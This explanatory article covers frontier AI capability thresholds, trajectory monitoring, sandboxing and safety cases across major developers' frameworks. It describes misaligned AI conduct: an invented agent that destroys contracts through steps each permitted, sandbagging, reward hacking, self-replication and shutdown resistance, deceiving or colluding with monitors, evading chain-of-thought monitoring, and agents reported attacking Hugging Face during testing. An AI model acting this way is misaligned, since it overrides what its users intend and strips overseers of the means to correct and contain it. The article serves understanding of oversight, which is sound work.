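# Capability thresholds for frontier AI models and the monitoring of agent trajectories

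## Capability thresholds, agent trajectories and safety cases explained

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance by an AI developer, at which certain safeguards become mandatory. Thresholds apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or extent of harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or restricting the computers it runs on. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets thresholds for three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the acceleration of AI research.

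Developers wrote the first capability thresholds in 2023, when people used frontier models mostly to get answers to questions. Many of these models now also work as agents, which pursue a task through repeated actions on a computer, sometimes for days. Two safeguards matter more for agents than they did for chatbots. One is monitoring the trajectory, which is the full ordered record of what an agent did. The other is isolation, which means technical limits on what a running model can reach. Developers have also begun to borrow the safety case from older industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

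### The basic rule

The developer defines a dangerous capability, tests for it, classifies the model by the result, applies the safeguards that the class requires, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, release or further development has to wait. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* calls this responsible capability scaling, and describes developers setting risk thresholds in advance, attaching measures to each one, and being ready to pause if those measures are not in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found conditions for halting development and deployment in the company policies it compared.

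OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the steps in some detail, and OpenAI (2026) still described it in May as the foundation of its approach. The framework covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it is measurable and could plausibly lead to harm on that scale. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.

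OpenAI tries to measure the most that an adversary could get out of a model. It therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work). It still treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to draw the ability out. Automated tests come first, and each has a score, set in advance, which indicates that the model may have reached a threshold. If doubt remains, OpenAI can order what it calls a deep dive, such as a laboratory study or red-teaming, in which experts try to make the system fail.

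An internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI decides whether the model has crossed a threshold by weighing the scores with other evidence, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. High capability amplifies existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open an unprecedented one. Sufficient safeguards must be in place before OpenAI deploys a High model, and during development for a Critical model, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

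Other developers use different terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards matched to a level of capability. It also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The exact wording has changed over the years.

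The last step, deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, depends most on judgement. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board of directors, which has a committee to review such decisions, can reverse the decision. The people who make this judgement therefore work for or oversee the company that built the model.

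### Capability, propensity and the two routes to harm

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A model may be able to break into a badly protected server but almost never attempt it without instructions, while a weaker model may attempt it often and fail. Capability tests do not show how often a model will use an ability, so researchers measure propensity separately. *PropensityBench* (2025) does this by placing models in settings that mirror real workplaces and giving them the dangerous capability ready-made, usually as a tool. The test then measures whether the model uses that capability, regardless of its own skill.

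The distinction matters because severe harm can happen in two ways. A person can misuse the model, for instance by asking it for help with a weapon, or the model can take harmful actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI's framework describes the second case in terms of a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developers and users intend. It adds that an outside adversary might also subvert a model into acting this way.

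With misuse, the user supplies the bad intention, so a threshold mainly needs to measure the model's ability. The developer can then argue that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring will catch offenders before they do unacceptable damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. Identity checks don't help against a model that acts without authorisation, so the developer has to argue instead that the model cannot carry out long tasks by itself, that its values or its obedience to instructions rule out the harm, that AI and human overseers will stop it in time, or that the system's design leaves it no means of doing the damage.

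Some of OpenAI's categories combine the two measures. For example, OpenAI defines sandbagging as a model's "ability and propensity" to respond to tests in a way that differs significantly from its performance under real conditions. A model that did this could score below its true ability on a capability test, and its classification would then be wrong. The framework addresses this by using test methods that overcome the problem or by assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's true ability.

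### How an agent works and what a trajectory records

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out tasks with several uncertain steps and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. An agent runs in a loop. The model receives a task and writes its reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought. It then makes a tool call, which is a request to a program such as a browser, a calendar or a command line. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which reasons about it and makes the next call. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is finished, it reaches a limit on time or cost, or somebody stops it.

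A trajectory contains, in order, the model's reasoning, messages, tool calls and the results of those calls. It therefore also shows what the model had found out at each point and, often, why it took the next step.

An invented example shows why the order matters. An office manager asks an agent to bring a shared drive under its storage limit by Friday. The company's settings let the agent read, copy and delete files, provided that it never deletes the only copy of anything. The agent takes five actions:

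1. It lists the folders on the drive by size and finds that the largest holds old supplier contracts.
2. It copies the contracts into the drive's temporary folder.
3. It deletes the original folder, which the settings allow because a copy exists.
4. It sets the temporary folder to clear itself every night instead of every month, because the copy still counts towards the limit.
5. It empties the recycle bin, as staff do every week.

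On Friday the drive is well under its limit and the contracts no longer exist. The settings allowed every action, and the agent completed the task, but the manager would have refused at once if asked whether to destroy the contracts. Step 4 changes a housekeeping setting, so a check on single actions finds nothing wrong with it. A reader can see the problem only by considering step 4 together with steps 2 and 3.

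OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) draws the same lesson from the company's own agents. A monitor has to assess both whether an action is allowed and what outcome the whole sequence is working towards. A trajectory monitor, usually another AI model, reviews the record as it grows. OpenAI's version can also pause the session and alert the user. In the example, a pause any time before the first nightly clearance would have saved the contracts.

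How well this works depends on monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without saying so. For that reason, some developers also use activation probes, which are small classifiers that work on a model's internal activity rather than its text. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes such probes as the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring, ahead of the AI reviewers that read the model's reasoning and tool use. A probe could in principle detect a problem when the written reasoning looks innocent, though it can also be wrong.

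Agents produce trajectories long before a model's public release. In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it based on graded results. Agents in these runs are prone to reward hacking, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes as completing tasks in risky, unintended ways to earn a higher reward. After training, developers often deploy the model internally, and their own staff use it for practical work. A misaligned agent could do damage at either stage, so monitoring that begins only at public release would miss it.

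### What isolation limits

Developers usually isolate a model in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where it can run programs with limited access to anything outside it. Limits on privileges restrict which tools, files and credentials the model may use. Limits at the host keep it from taking over the computer running the sandbox, often with a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. Limits on the network restrict which other machines it can contact, and can cut a whole cluster of computers off from the internet. OpenAI builds its research systems from these three layers, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) classifies isolation in much the same way in its guidance for testing agents, under tooling, host and network.

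The boundary does not have to enclose the model itself. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a guide to the institute's testing software, explains that the main program handles the model's tool calls, while work such as running code often has to happen in a separate environment. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI's coding agent Codex similarly runs commands on a customer's own machine within file and network limits that the customer controls (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*).

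Isolation limits what an agent can reach but doesn't control what it does within those limits. In the example, a sandbox without access to the contracts folder would have saved the contracts, but one with ordinary rights over the shared drive, which the task seemed to require, would have made no difference. A developer can't tighten the limits until nothing can go wrong, because an agent that can't open files or contact other machines is of little use to an office. OpenAI therefore relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment. As the model moves towards release and gets wider access, the company relies more on the model's alignment and the controls built into the product.

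### Safety cases

A threshold policy covers all of a developer's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts and illustrates them with a sketch for an imaginary model on general release. The paper does not claim that the sketch would be sound or sufficient for a real model.

| Part | What it contains | In the sketch |
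|---|---|---|
| Claim | What must be true for the system to be safe enough | The yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million |
| Argument | Why the evidence supports the claim | The system could not cause such an event even if it tried |
| Evidence | Test results and other records, with an account of how they came about | Capability tests, consultation of experts, a report by outside red-teamers |
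| Stated setting | The conditions under which the argument holds | Anyone with a free account has access, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff |

A safety case differs from a file of test reports because it includes an argument. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until somebody shows otherwise, and they require the developer to explain why the evidence is enough. Besides reporting that the model stayed below the company's thresholds, the case must justify those thresholds by showing that a model below them is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way. The case can also stop applying when its stated setting changes. In the sketch, the tests allow for a margin of later improvement, including a year's progress in scaffolds and prompting. Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

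The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Energy, petrochemical and transport companies had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that following rules did not make a company think through everything that could go wrong. Safety cases later spread to aerospace, defence and self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that critics say safety cases create false assurance.

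A safety case is harder to make for frontier AI than for a reactor or an airliner in at least one respect, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody designed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

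### How classification, monitoring and isolation fit together

A model's classification determines how much its safety case has to prove. If the model is below every threshold, the developer can argue that it is unable to cause the harm in question, as in the sketch, and capability tests supply most of the evidence. If the model is classified as High in an area, the developer can no longer make that argument there, and must show before deployment that the safeguards hold or that the model will not use its dangerous capabilities. The developer of a Critical model must already show this during development, when it knows less about how the model behaves.

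Monitoring and isolation then become part of the evidence, and both need to be tested. OpenAI suggests that red-teamers train a hostile agent, or pretend to be one, and measure how much of its harmful behaviour the monitors catch. To test isolation, it suggests attacking the real barriers and also running "canary evaluations", in which the model faces simpler and weaker barriers, because a model that cannot get past these is unlikely to get past the real ones.

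Cybersecurity is a special case because the skills used to break into computers can also help a model escape a sandbox. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model which could get around sandboxing or monitoring might compromise the company's ability to track and limit all the other risks. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, as well as safeguards against misuse before release. The fact that a sandbox contained one model is also only weak evidence that it will contain a more capable successor, so the developer has to test it again.

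## 2023 to 2026: developers write the thresholds

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first set of capability thresholds from a major AI developer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI published theirs in 2025. METR first proposed policies of this kind, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The developers have since borrowed from one another. OpenAI notes that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track.

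The companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them. Several revisions have changed what a threshold obliges a company to do.

### OpenAI's first version and its replacement

In 2023 OpenAI tracked four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each area, once before and once after applying safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it was rated high or lower after safeguards (OpenAI, 2023).

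Version 2 replaced this system on 15 April 2025. OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings because it had not used them in its practical work. It also stopped repeating capability tests on models with safeguards on, an approach it now called flawed. A model that has learned to refuse will score badly on such a test, but that score doesn't show whether a determined user could get around the refusals. OpenAI now rates the model's ability without safeguards and assesses each safeguard separately.

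Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the dangers. But the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while High in version 2 describes the model's ability before safeguards, so OpenAI could have released some of the same models under either version. OpenAI did replace a fixed ceiling on the rating after safeguards with a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

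### What OpenAI tracks

Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

Three categories passed. The table gives the two thresholds for each, and what OpenAI requires once a model is High.

| Category | High | Critical | Required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, can make a biological threat from start to finish without people | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
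| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without people, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
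| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed | Security controls |

If a model reaches the Critical level in any category, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such standard in April 2025. It wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

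A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls before release. OpenAI treats that level as an early sign that AI research may be speeding up, and as a deadline for progress on the larger safety and security investments that a Critical model would need.

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release and any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, including significant agents that only its staff use. A change to an existing model can also require a new assessment, for example if OpenAI lets customers train the model further or publishes its weights (the numerical values that make up the model). OpenAI can also select a version for assessment partway through development if it expects the version to pose a severe risk before release.

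### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria. The company now handles it through rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing and quoted OpenAI's 2023 definition of Critical persuasion, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Such a model seems capable of causing severe harm, so OpenAI's reasoning fits the persuasive abilities of ordinary chatbots better than it fits the 2023 threshold.

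Other capabilities became research categories, which OpenAI studies but does not yet track in full. There are five. One is sandbagging, and three others also bear directly on agents:

- **Long-range autonomy** is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment.

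- **Autonomous replication and adaptation** is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI's planned response is to turn this into a tracked category.
- **Undermining safeguards** includes deceiving overseers, colluding with the AI models that monitor it, and planting weaknesses in safety software. If OpenAI finds this in a High or Critical model, the case for its safeguards must hold up despite it.

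The fifth category is nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI argued that it could not fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that access to fissile material remained a major physical barrier.

Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication had both been part of the old model autonomy category. OpenAI kept self-improvement as a tracked category but stopped fully tracking these two because it considered their threat models too immature. Fifteen months later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Long-range action without human direction was by then a practical problem, but the framework had no High or Critical threshold for it.

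### How OpenAI reaches a decision

The Safety Advisory Group works from two documents. The Capabilities Report sets out the test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each one, evidence of how well they work, and the risk that remains. For every safeguard, staff must choose how to measure its effectiveness and set a minimum result.

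The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. It also considers whether similar models from other companies are already available. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot block a release by withholding its recommendation. Employees may ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, and may report suspected violations.

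### The promised third version

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Free Press Journal reported that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated back to 2023. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach was not the only reason for its new safety measures, which it described as part of a wider tightening of its standards.

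OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of its framework by the end of November 2026. It had expected to update the framework before reaching the Critical level, but *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version when OpenAI classified its first Critical model on 1 September. On 28 September OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework to codify its practices for safety cases. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases and a safety review before each new stage of a model's development.

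### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use when handling dangerous organisms. In the 2023 policy, ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so by the time it had an ASL-3 model.

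This scheme used one label for both the danger and the protection against it, until Anthropic separated them in October 2024. Capability thresholds then described what a model could do, and ASLs described the safeguards it needed. A model could therefore need stronger safeguards against biological weapons misuse while remaining below the thresholds in other areas.

Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) are levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. In September 2025 the company added a CCL for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier. Google DeepMind also extended its safety case reviews, which already covered public releases, to large-scale internal deployments of models that could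 greatly accelerate AI research.

In its framework of February 2025, Meta first describes a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and then assesses whether its model would uniquely enable someone to bring it about. This assessment matters particularly for Meta because it has released the weights of many models and cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

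The table compares the four policies as they stood at the end of 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research | The same weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; AI research; misaligned reasoning (exploratory) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons |
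| Levels | High and Critical | Capability thresholds, each matched to an ASL | One or more CCLs in each domain | Moderate, high and critical risk |
| What a level triggers | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too | The security and deployment safeguards of the matching ASL | Security measures, and a safety case review before deployment | High: no release, and access for a small group only. Critical: development stops |
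| Who decides | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies | Senior decision-makers |
| Under uncertainty | Further tests; may treat a model as past a threshold that it cannot rule out | Acts as though the model has crossed the threshold | Early-warning tests raise an alert before a model reaches a CCL | Relies on expert judgement as well as tests |

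xAI's framework of August 2025 doesn't fit the table because it has no comparable series of capability levels. xAI set limits on how its models behave in certain tests. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons, and had to lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty. These limits are easier for an outsider to check than "sufficiently minimize". However, they measure the model's propensity to comply or lie, and show little about how much harm it could do if somebody got around its refusals. A model could also lie in almost half of the honesty cases and still pass.

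### Rules that depend on competitors

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities grew faster than its ability to make them safe. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on disclosure. Risk Reports assess the dangers of Anthropic's models and the safeguards against them, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out planned improvements.

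The argument for this change is that if one careful company pauses, a less careful one may take the lead. The drawback is that the promise no longer binds in a close race, when the pressure to continue is greatest. The public can learn about a danger from Risk Reports, but the reports don't oblige Anthropic to stop.

OpenAI's framework has its own clause on competitors. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, the clause ties OpenAI's standard partly to that of a less careful competitor. Fortune described the clause more broadly, as a willingness to consider releasing a critical-risk model if another company had already released a similar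 one.

By late 2026 OpenAI was arguing for shared thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The industry would limit how far AI may surpass human abilities and raise the limit as safety techniques improve. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing the next threshold.

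Unlike High and Critical, the proposed thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI suggested using alongside other tests. Perplexity tracks general ability, so a model could reach a shared threshold before anyone had found a particular dangerous skill in it. At the first threshold, monitorability would take priority. OpenAI argued that common standards would keep careful developers from losing ground to others, the same problem that led Anthropic to weaken its pause.

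### Does flexible wording leave developers to judge themselves?

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but inadequate, especially on misalignment. One complaint was that OpenAI gives no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Without a stated level, one executive could accept a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of severe harm, another could insist on one in a million, and both could claim to have minimised the risk sufficiently.

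Developers have reasonable grounds for some of this flexibility. OpenAI's automated tests are proxies, and a faulty test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. OpenAI also notes that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but that a high score on them does not prove the model has it. A rule based on scores alone would require the company to act on a score even when the test was faulty. Meta similarly argued in its framework that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to provide definitive numerical measures.

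Safeguards raise the same difficulty. OpenAI describes its list of safeguards as illustrative because many of the techniques need further research. A fixed list could require a company to keep using a method that attackers had learned to defeat. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that developers can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so testing has to keep up.

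Flexibility can also lead to more caution. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in an unreleased model. OpenAI had only preliminary results, but it paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements. A rule that required a definite score before a pause would have allowed the work to continue.

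These arguments justify using judgement to read tests and choose safeguards, but they don't justify making the company the only judge. OpenAI arranges outside testing of capabilities if it decides that a deployment warrants it and if such testing is "available and feasible". Outside opinions on the evidence are optional. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and, for models past the High threshold, information about its safeguards, but it may shorten or redact both. Its list of what it will publish does not include the minimum result for each safeguard.

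A numerical limit on risk would help only if someone could check it. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case used such a limit, but no developer has enough experience with frontier agents to support one directly. It would be more useful for developers to publish the minimum results for safeguards and let someone outside the company decide whether a model has met them. Outside audits became part of the debate over safety cases in autumn 2026.

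### What California and the European Union add

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Both largely leave developers to define their own thresholds.

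OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for its own practices, including those that go further than the law. The two documents differ in several ways:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
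| Main areas | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers, still exploratory for most loss-of-control risks and not yet set for manipulation |
| Models | Models for release, significant internal agents and, at Critical, models in development | Mainly models in external use, with some internal use where a model might evade oversight |

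For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical. The larger changes concern persuasion and loss of control. Persuasion returns as harmful manipulation, although OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better response to it than testing beforehand. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. At Tier 2 in this category, a model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably show whether the model is escaping human control.

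The rules also create a public record. OpenAI must document its assessment of each covered model in a report that explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that explanation fail. For its most capable models covered by the EU rules, it decides at least every six months whether the report needs an update. OpenAI must publish any material change to the governance framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. It reviews the whole framework at least once a year.

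These duties make it harder to weaken a published rule quietly. They don't determine whether a safeguard is good enough, because OpenAI still refers to "acceptable levels" of risk and "appropriate safety margins" without giving numbers. The document also has limited coverage of training, since it mainly concerns models that OpenAI has deployed.

California has since sued OpenAI under its older unfair competition and public nuisance laws to try to hold the company to its assurances about training and testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI responded in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that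 every major AI laboratory had identified. If the court accepts the state's argument, a developer could face legal consequences for public promises about safety even if no AI law required them.

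## May 2025 to spring 2026: the first models treated as past a threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. That July OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, and in February 2026 it applied those for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex. Both companies acted as a precaution because their tests could no longer clearly rule out that the models were past the thresholds, though neither company had proved that they were.

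### How Anthropic classified Claude Opus 4

Classification begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and what help they would need. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 describes a threat from people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic concentrated on biology because a pandemic could do the most damage. Making a biological weapon takes many steps that require skill and often fail, so Anthropic mainly tested whether the model could help with long tasks, not whether it would reveal single facts.

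The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions that weren't trained to refuse dangerous requests. It gave them search and biology tools, studied their failures and rewrote the prompts. It included every snapshot's scores in the final report because different snapshots were strongest in different areas. On one virology task, the finished model outscored the helpful-only versions.

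Anthropic then compared the scores with a mark for each test:

| Test | Mark | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model's help | Up to 2.8 times the unaided score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant extra risk | 2.53 times |
| An agent carries out two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
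| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above the mark, like an older Claude model |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

These results were mixed. Claude Opus 4 passed the upper mark on one virology task but did slightly worse than older Claude models on the weapons questions. Anthropic also asked biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte to question the model over three days. They found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

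The planning trial was small, with 8 to 10 people in each group. Participants had up to two days to write their plans. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. The ratio between the two averages was 2.53. If the true averages were 12% and 76%, the ratio would be more than 6. If they were 38% and 50%, it would be only 1.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range runs from well below the acceptable mark of 2.8 to above the dangerous one. Every participant made at least one critical mistake. Anthropic decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger.

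One internal team wrote up the evidence and another criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. Anthropic explained at the time that its policy required the stronger safeguards for a model unless the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, which raised the planning score by a factor of 1.7, met that condition and stayed at ASL-2.

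Anthropic had decided to protect its next leading model before it had these results. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use. The safeguards included classifiers that read users' requests and the model's answers to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened its protection against theft of the model's weights, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. It reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

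### ChatGPT agent and the effect of small gains

ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run programs and work with a customer's files. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classified as High in biology. The tests in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) showed no large improvement over earlier models. On virology questions, a helpful-only version did no better than earlier models. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it scored higher than any earlier model but below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. It also scored below the experts' combined answers on a test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually learn by doing the work.

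The agent's clearest advantage was its ability to search. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of scientific papers. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students with laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement, and the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

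OpenAI acted because its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and a series of minor improvements can take a model over a threshold without any single release standing out. If OpenAI had compared each model only with the one before it, it might never have found a reason to act. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praised the decision to classify ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 in August 2025.

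### GPT-5.3-Codex and cyberattacks

In November 2025 OpenAI judged its coding agent GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below the High threshold in cybersecurity, but expected models to cross it soon. The next version, GPT-5.2-Codex, was also below High, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*. GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February 2026.

For OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills. It matched a test to each skill:

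| Skill | Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | Main limit of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using serious software flaws | Professional "capture the flag" puzzles, which involve breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden text | About the same as GPT-5.2-Codex | About the same as GPT-5.3-Codex | Tests isolated skills along scripted routes |
| Working consistently | CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications | 90% | 87% | Covers web applications only |
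| Carrying out a whole attack | Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks | 80% | 53% | No defenders who could interrupt the attack |

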